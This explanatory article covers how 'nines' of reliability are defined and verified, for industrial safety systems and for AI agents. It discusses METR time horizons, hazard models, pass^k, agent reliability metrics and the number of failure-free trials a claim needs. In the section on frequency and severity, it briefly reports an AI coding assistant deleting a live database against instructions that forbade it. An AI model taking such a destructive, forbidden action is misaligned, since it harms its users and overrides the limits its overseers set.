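# Nines of reliability in AI systems: what 99.9 or 99.99 percent means and why it is hard to verify

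## How reliability is counted in nines and how industries set the target

Nines of reliability are shorthand for success rates close to 100 percent. A system that works 99 times in 100 has two nines, one that works 999 times in 1,000 has three, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. Refiners grade the purity of gold and industrial gases this way, and computer and telephone companies use nines to advertise how much of the time a service is up. The same count can describe an AI system, for instance by the share of questions a model answers correctly. Applying it to AI is harder than it looks, because one percentage can refer to several different quantities and a high figure takes a lot of evidence to support.

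Two terms come first. A failure is an outcome that breaks a stated requirement, so every reliability figure depends on what the requirement says. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job: a query, a task, an emergency. If p is the probability that the system fails on a demand, then

number of nines = −log₁₀(p)

and p = 0.001 gives three nines. For a service that should run all year round, the same percentage also translates into time lost.

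| Nines | Success | Failures per million demands | Downtime per year, if the figure is availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | 3.65 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | 53 minutes |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | 5.3 minutes |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 | 32 seconds |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 0.1 | 3.2 seconds |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 0.01 | 0.32 seconds |
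| 9 | 99.9999999% | 0.001 | 0.03 seconds |

By the same formula, 99.95 percent is 3.3 nines, because −log₁₀(0.0005) is about 3.3, although people often call it "three and a half nines". Going from 99.9 to 99.95 percent halves the failures and adds 0.3 of a nine, and going from there to 99.99 percent cuts the remaining failures to a fifth and adds 0.7.

*Nines of Reliability*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, uses an example to show why the logarithm is useful. Raising a system's reliability from 62 to 63 percent adds 0.012 nines, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.301, about 25 times as much, because the first change removes one failure in 38 and the second removes half of them. Where a single failure is ruinous, an extra nine makes the expected lifespan ten times as long, since the average wait for the first failure is 1/p demands, where p is the probability of failure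 on each demand.

The number of nines measures how often a system fails, not how much harm each failure does. Moving from one nine to two prevents 90,000 failures in a million demands, and moving from five to six prevents nine. Whether preventing those nine justifies the engineering work depends on whether they are misspelt names or crashed aircraft.

### Availability, failures per demand and failures per hour

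In ordinary speech, people use "99.9 percent reliable" for three different measures. Availability is the share of time a service is up. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the service gets a given job wrong. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour or a mile.

An AI service that is up 99.9 percent of the time and gets 5 percent of its answers wrong has three nines of availability but only 1.3 nines of correctness. If a million questions arrive evenly over the year, 1,000 of them find the service down, and 49,950 of the other 999,000 get a wrong answer. Raising availability to five nines would be expensive and would reduce the number of questions left without a correct answer only from 50,950 to about 50,010. The number of wrong answers per hour also depends on traffic. With the same model, the running service gives ten wrong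 answers an hour at 200 questions an hour and a thousand at 20,000.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two researchers at NASA, set out the conversion from demands to hours. As Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, write it, a program that receives K inputs per unit of time, and fails on each with the same probability p, will have failed at least once by time t with probability

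1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A number of nines means little without the unit it is counted over. A flight-control program may take ten inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. At six nines per input, it has a 3.5 percent chance of failing within the hour. Butler and Finelli find that, at that rate, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight requires a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which is between fourteen and fifteen nines.

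An availability figure also doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. A service with three nines may be down for one working day a year or for 86 seconds every day. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that in air traffic control, rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, or than certain kinds of wrong output, so it would be wise to limit the number of incidents as well as the total downtime.

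Industries choose a measure of reliability that suits what the system does. A failure rate suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous. A probability of failure on demand suits one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system, and availability suits a telephone switch or an airline's booking system. If a task has a natural length, the requirement can be the probability of completing it without a failure. For flight controls that may mean a figure per flight, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing and an hourly average would hide this.

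### The mix of demands and the level of confidence

Software failures can be described with probability even though programs do not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain that the faults are present from the start, and that the randomness comes from the sequence of inputs the program receives from its environment. An unchanged program can therefore fail at random times.

A failure probability therefore applies only to a system in a particular use. Engineers call the mix of demands in that use, and how often each occurs, the operational profile. Suppose an AI assistant gets 1 percent of billing questions and 20 percent of tax questions wrong. It will fail on 2.9 percent of demands at a company whose customers ask nine billing questions for every tax question, and on 10.5 percent at a company whose customers ask equal numbers of each. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the reliability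 of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

A test covers only a sample of demands, so a system worse than claimed can pass by luck. A 95 percent confidence level means that such a system would pass at most 5 percent of the time if testers repeated the procedure. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of being as good as claimed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects conservative estimates from the companies it oversees, and its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), defines these as estimates with 95 to 99 percent confidence.

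### Working back from tolerable harm

Established industries mostly set targets by estimating how much harm people will tolerate, and engineers then divide that amount among the parts of the system. Telephony is a mild case, because an outage usually means only lost calls and money. The Bell System, which carried most American telephone traffic for much of the twentieth century, required its switches to be down for no more than three minutes a year, an availability of 99.9994 percent, or a little over five nines. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the switches reportedly met the requirement until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The limit for one of the main computers in a planned American air traffic control system was three seconds a year, or seven nines.

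Civil aviation sets stricter limits for more severe failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, accepts a failure that causes passengers no more than discomfort up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 100,000 hours for a failure that causes distress and possibly injuries, and once in 10 million hours for one that seriously injures or kills a few people. A catastrophic failure, which causes many deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

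The last number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the frequency of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems combined. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, a round figure, and limited each to an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an aircraft had a thousand such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, they would add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the rate the authority started with for severe accidents from all causes.

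Littlewood and Strigini restate the target as a probability of about 0.1 that one such failure occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. This assumes about 100 million flight hours in total, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. They consider the requirement reasonable because the system is probably one of many critical ones on board. If a hundred failure conditions were each at the limit, the same fleet would have an average of ten catastrophes over that period.

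The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and it does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The rule also forbids designs in which any single failure leads to catastrophe. The calculations mostly leave out software errors, which Littlewood and Strigini note are excluded from the 10⁻⁹ requirement. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined process of specification, design and checking, with more rigour where the consequences of failure are worse.

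Nuclear protection systems act only when something goes wrong, so their targets are set as a probability of failure per demand. The aim is to limit how often an emergency occurs without protection, which is the frequency of emergencies multiplied by the probability that protection fails. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year and the protection fails once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected emergency should occur about once in 10,000 years.

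At Sizewell B, a British reactor, the computerised protection system alone was claimed to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. With a hardware backup system, the combined claim for the most frequent faults was 10⁻⁷. The French companies EDF and Areva later proposed the UK EPR reactor, with two computer-based systems at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and multiplied these figures to reach 10⁻⁹. Multiplying is valid only if the two systems fail independently. An inspector at the Health and Safety Executive, then the nuclear regulator, judged in the *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* that the claims for the two systems would prove "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate".

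EDF and Areva had tried weaker claims, but these raised the plant's estimated risk close to or beyond the regulator's basic safety levels. The companies needed the stronger claims to reach acceptable risk figures, which is a poor reason to believe the claims. After the regulator objected, they offered lower claims for the computers and a backup that does not rely on a computer. ONR now treats a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand as the best justifiable claim for a single computer-based safety system, though it leaves room for better techniques. Without a robust justification, the limit is about 0.3, or roughly half a nine.

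### The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508

Many other industries take their targets from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It applies to equipment that is separate from a plant's ordinary controls and acts when they fail. The standard sorts this equipment into four safety integrity levels (SILs). O'Sullivan's *Safety integrity levels* tabulates them for systems that act on demand and for systems that work continuously.

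| Level | Failure probability per demand | Nines per demand | Risk reduction | Failure probability per hour, continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² | 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ | 2 to 3 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 3 to 4 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 4 to 5 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

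A team of designers, operators and safety specialists chooses the level by asking how bad the accident would be, how likely it is, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. If the ordinary controls of a chemical plant would let a vessel burst once in ten years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 20,000 years, the safety system has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. It may therefore fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3.

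The figures in the hourly column look far stricter than those in the demand column, mostly because the units differ. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system that faces one emergency a year and fails in one of every 1,000 emergencies leaves about 10⁻⁷ unprotected emergencies per hour. The strictest hourly figure is the same as aviation's. The strictest per-demand figure is 10⁻⁵, which is four orders of magnitude less strict than the combined claim for the UK EPR.

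The tolerable failure rate also depends on what the system replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Surgeons are known to fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the present risk, and it could operate where a human surgeon cannot. Military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because crews need sophisticated equipment to protect them from the enemy, even though simpler equipment would be safer to operate.

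### Achieving a level and demonstrating it

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between setting a reliability requirement, building a system to meet it, and gaining justified confidence that the system does. A system may meet its target even though nobody can show that it does. The Bell switches did well, judging by the service record of very many copies. But a new design has no such record when someone must decide whether to use it, and the number of failure-free trials needed in its place grows tenfold with each added nine.

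A certificate does not close this gap. IEC 61508 recommends stricter working practices for each higher level, and a manufacturer who follows them can present a product as SIL 3. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that users of the standard still had not agreed on what those practices prove about the reliability a system achieves. Some engineers they respect would rather not demand probabilities for design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini would state every claim together with the confidence it deserves. The same test results may support a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand with high confidence and 10⁻⁴ with much less, so a buyer who hears only "four nines" cannot tell how strongly the evidence supports that figure.

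The difficulty of verifying reliability depends heavily on the level. An error rate of 5 percent, like that of the AI service above, shows up within a few dozen graded answers. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single copy of the system running continuously would take an average of 114,000 years to fail once.

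## What a success rate means for a model or an AI agent

A popular AI service handles so many requests that even very rare failures happen every day, and how reliable it looks depends on what one counts. Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day with an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions such as searching the web, editing files and running programs. Each query takes the agent 100 steps, and each step succeeds 99.999 percent of the time, or five nines. If a single wrong step spoils the answer, about one query in 1,000 fails, so the success rate per query is three nines. A customer who sends ten queries a day then has a 2.6 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure, and the company has about a million failures a day.

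The same conversion works for any success rate per query.

| Success per query | Failures per day across the service | Chance that a customer has no failure in a year | Chance that the service has no failure in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 2.6% | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 69% | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 1,000 | 99.6% | practically zero |
| 99.9999999% | 1 | 99.9996% | 37% |
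| 99.9999999999% | 0.001 | 99.9999996% | 99.9% |

The service needs twelve nines per query to have a 99.9 percent chance of getting through a day without a failure. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the figure per query. A company needs the total if a single failure could ruin it, for example by exposing its customers' data.

The customer column is also calculated as if failures fell on customers at random. If a model handles English well and Welsh badly, Welsh speakers see failures every week and most other customers see almost none, so the average customer's year describes neither group.

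### Compounding over the steps of a task

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and all of them must succeed, the task succeeds with probability

pⁿ

At 99 percent per step, an agent completes a 70-step task about half the time, because 0.99⁷⁰ is 0.495.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
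| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

As long as failures are rare, making a task ten times as long lowers its reliability by one nine. An agent that must complete a 100-step task 99.9 percent of the time therefore needs a success rate of about 99.999 percent on each step.

The formula is exact only if every step is equally reliable, steps fail independently, and the agent never recovers from an error. Unequal reliability affects the estimate least. If 99 steps succeed 99.999 percent of the time and one succeeds 95 percent of the time, the task succeeds 94.9 percent of the time, and the formula gives 95.0 percent if we use the average step reliability. But the average doesn't show that one step causes nearly all the failures. Making the other 99 steps perfect would add only a tenth of a percentage point, so any substantial improvement has to come from the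 weak step.

Task success rates also depend on whether failures at different steps are linked. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions on one task in 100, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other errors. It fails on 1 percent of steps, as in the top row of the table, but completes 99 percent of its 100-step tasks, rather than the 37 percent expected if failures were independent.

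A longer task can also make each step harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. Each of 100 chains had a 48-step version and a 24-step version made up of its first half, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. The task is artificial, but it shows that a per-step success rate measured on short tasks can be too high for long ones.

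An agent that can correct its own mistakes succeeds more often. If it gets 1 percent of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1 percent of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37 to 90 percent. Having several copies of the agent vote at each step is another way to get this gain. Neither method helps once the agent has done something it cannot undo, such as sending an email.

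The pⁿ curve is a fair first approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, tested whether a pⁿ curve, a straight line or a threshold best described the decline in success as tasks get longer. The pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, though beating two alternatives is a modest test. The exceptions matter for anyone who wants many nines, because in those cases strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical task length and then their success rate dropped sharply. Good results on shorter tasks did not predict the drop.

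### METR's time horizons and the constant-hazard model

Steps are hard to count in open-ended work because the agent decides which ones to take. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on software and research-engineering tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts its success rate from the human completion time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

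Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated each minute of human work as a step that carries the same risk of failure. The chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far, is called the hazard. If it is constant, an agent with 50 percent horizon T₅₀ completes a task of length t with probability

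S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The horizon then behaves like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, the 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9 percent horizon is 1/693 of it. Each additional nine divides the horizon by ten. An agent that completes half of 16-hour tasks would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about five hours, 99 percent of 14-minute tasks and 99.9 percent of 83-second tasks.

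Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon doubled every seven months. Ord calculates that at that pace, each additional nine at a given task length takes about two years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would reduce the time for each nine to about 13 months.

METR publishes time horizons only for success rates of 50 and 80 percent. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and would be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. For example, if one task in 100 is impossible because of a mistake in its set-up, even a perfect agent scores 99 percent.

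In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

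### Whether the hazard is constant

Comparing a model's horizons at 50 and 80 percent gives a quick check of whether its hazard is constant, in which case the ratio should be about 0.32. Ord noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5 was further from the prediction in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. A constant hazard would have put the 80 percent horizon at 44 minutes.

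The analyst Gus Hamilton tested the idea more formally by fitting a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Ord puts the typical value of k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For the same 50 percent horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones, so the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability are shorter than the half-life model predicts.

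How much further depends on the curve. The table below extends GPT-5's horizons using three curves. The constant-hazard curve matches only the 50 percent figure. The Weibull curve and METR's own log-logistic curve match both published figures.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
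| Weibull | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Nobody can do a meaningful software task in 0.4 seconds, so the last column shows the risk of extrapolating this far. The estimates differ even more when the curves are fitted to all of the task results. Hamilton's Weibull fit gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic fit does, although the two fit the data about equally well. Ord concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

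Even a firmly established value of k would not show whether the hazard changes during a task, because METR's curve compares different tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard within each task. On average, the agent succeeds on 72 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of ten-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched the 72 percent would give less than 4 percent at ten hours. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard falls during a task, but it stays constant, and the average looks this way because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easier kind.

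Zhao proves a general version of this point. If tasks differ in difficulty by a factor that multiplies the hazard, a fitted Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 shows only that the parameter within each task is at least 0.6, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task can narrow this down. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The horizon at which four runs all succeed should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies a k of about 1.6, which means a rising hazard.

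That inference assumes that the opening minutes of a long task are as easy as a short task, and the arithmetic experiment shows that this can be false. Comparing the two halves of the 48-step chains in the same experiment is a more direct test. In the first of Zhao's trials, success on all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had gone as well as the first. The hazard therefore rose steeply on one artificial task, but whether it also rises on METR's software tasks is still an open question.

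Human completion time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If the hazard were constant per minute of human time, an agent with a high success rate would fail roughly 15 times as often on the 30-minute tasks. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

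The half-life rule is still useful for rough estimates near the 50 percent horizon. It cannot support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability, because the data come from much lower success rates, and curves that agree at those rates diverge widely at very high ones.

### Failing on some tasks or some of the time

Two agents can both have a 90 percent success rate but behave differently. One might always succeed on 90 percent of tasks and always fail on the other 10 percent, while the other might have a 90 percent chance of success on every task. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both about the same score.

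If a program or a person can recognise a failure, one retry cuts the erratic agent's failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a second cuts it to 0.1 percent. Retrying doesn't help the consistent agent, which fails on the same tasks each time, but its users can learn which tasks not to give it and rely on it for the rest.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. In 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same result, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. Repeated runs therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Running 100 tasks ten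 times each gives 1,000 results, but if the agent is fully consistent, they contain no more information than running each task once.

A measure called pass^k (read "pass to the power k") separates the two kinds of agent. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, then

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

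For the consistent agent, pass^8 is 90 percent, the same as for a single attempt. For the erratic agent, it is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It makes the erratic agent look almost perfect, with a pass@8 of 99.999999 percent. pass@k is suitable when someone can pick out a successful attempt, while pass^k is better for a customer service agent that has to treat every caller correctly.

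Testers don't know pᵢ and have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. On average it gives the right answer, provided that n is at least k. Simply raising the observed success rate to the power k does not. For a task with a true success rate of 90 percent and five runs, that shortcut gives an average of 70 percent for pass^5, when the true value is 59 percent.

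An estimate that is right on average can still be very noisy. With five runs and k = 5, each task scores 1 if all five runs succeed and 0 otherwise. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, its measured pass^5 on a benchmark of 26 tasks will fall within 19 percentage points of the true 59 percent about 95 percent of the time. With 165 tasks, the margin is about 7.5 points. These margins cover only random variation between runs, and a different selection of tasks would add more.

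Five runs also reveal little about an agent's reliability on any one task. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row and looking perfect. Such a small test also hardly distinguishes two nines from three, since an agent with two nines gets five successes in a row 95 percent of the time and an agent with three nines does so 99.5 percent of the time.

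### Agent reliability as a set of scores

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) defines twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions, for measuring how dependably agents behave. The metrics draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: success or failure, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the cost |
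| Robustness | Success with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its results, scored in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA is a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contain errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, injected faults with a probability of 20 percent and altered the format of the data returned by tools.

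Over the 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' did, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures.

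These results generalize only so far, because the tests used just two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where they could. They note that this may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

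The scores do not translate into nines, because Rabanser and colleagues designed them to be independent of accuracy. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task on which the agent always fails gets 1, the same as one on which it always succeeds, and a task on which it succeeds half the time gets 0. The consistent agent with a 90 percent success rate would score 1, and the erratic agent 0.64. Robustness is a ratio of success rates, so an agent whose accuracy stays at 10 percent when conditions change gets full marks. An agent that completed the same tenth of the tasks in the same way every time, and knew which tasks those were, could get a perfect overall score while failing nine times in ten.

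With five runs, the consistency score is also biased upwards. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average because its observed success rate differs from one half by chance.

Reliability needs its own measure for agents that succeed 60 or 90 percent of the time, because users can learn a lot from how those agents' failures are spread. Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability makes a separate measure unnecessary only close to perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. The objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable has more force at the reliability levels that safety engineers ask for. An agent with 99.9 percent accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.996 however its failures are spread, so the score hardly helps to distinguish three nines from four.

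Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as a working tool and say explicitly that agents still lack some of what classical reliability requires. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Its operational profile is open-ended, since it may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. Its working conditions also change with the software and people around it. Until someone settles these points for a particular use, a claim such as "four nines" has no definite meaning.

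### Frequency and severity

A success rate counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both complete 80 percent of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix. The other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. In a real case, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it.

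The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. The overall average excludes this score because good marks for consistency could otherwise offset a small chance of disaster.

Multiplying has a similar drawback within the safety score. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation on 1 percent of tasks. A company might accept the first agent and reject the second. Aviation avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for each class of failure. An agent could likewise have a target of two nines for clumsy wording, four for wrong refunds and six for leaking personal data.

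Small benchmarks can check only the least strict of these targets. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and serious violations were rare. Running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs. An agent that leaked customer data once per 1,000 runs on average would have an 88 percent chance of leaking nothing in those 130, even if runs were independent and the benchmark matched real use.

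## How many failure-free trials a reliability claim needs

An agent that leaks customer data once in 1,000 runs will usually pass a test of 130 runs, but a longer test is harder to pass by luck. If a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it completes n trials without a failure with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

This formula gives the length of a zero-failure test, which a system passes only if every trial succeeds. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p. They need enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time, since any worse system would pass even less often. If α is the chance of a false pass that they will accept, n has to satisfy

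(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

which gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996. At 95 percent confidence the formula therefore simplifies to

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule also gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out only death rates above 1 percent.

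The exact formula gives these numbers of clean trials.

| Claimed success rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 99.999% | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 99.9999% | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Each added nine requires ten times as many failure-free trials, while raising confidence from 90 to 99 percent only doubles the number. For example, 4,603 failure-free trials support a claim of three nines at 99 percent confidence or 3.2 nines at 95 percent.

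Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99 percent confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. He reports that engineers ran such a test on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, after the reactor had its licence. The assessors deciding on the licence had results from intensive testing, but the test cases did not match the demands the system would meet in operation, so the results could not support a direct reliability claim. The experts agreed that the evidence as a whole justified 10⁻³ rather than the 10⁻⁴ originally required. Re-examining the plant's safety case showed that 10⁻³ was enough.

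AI evaluations are often too small to support three nines even when the model makes no mistakes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) audited eight safety test suites, which are collections of prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model. One suite, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that produces nothing harmful on any of them could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57 percent on prompts of that kind. A suite four times as large would lower that limit only to 0.14 percent.

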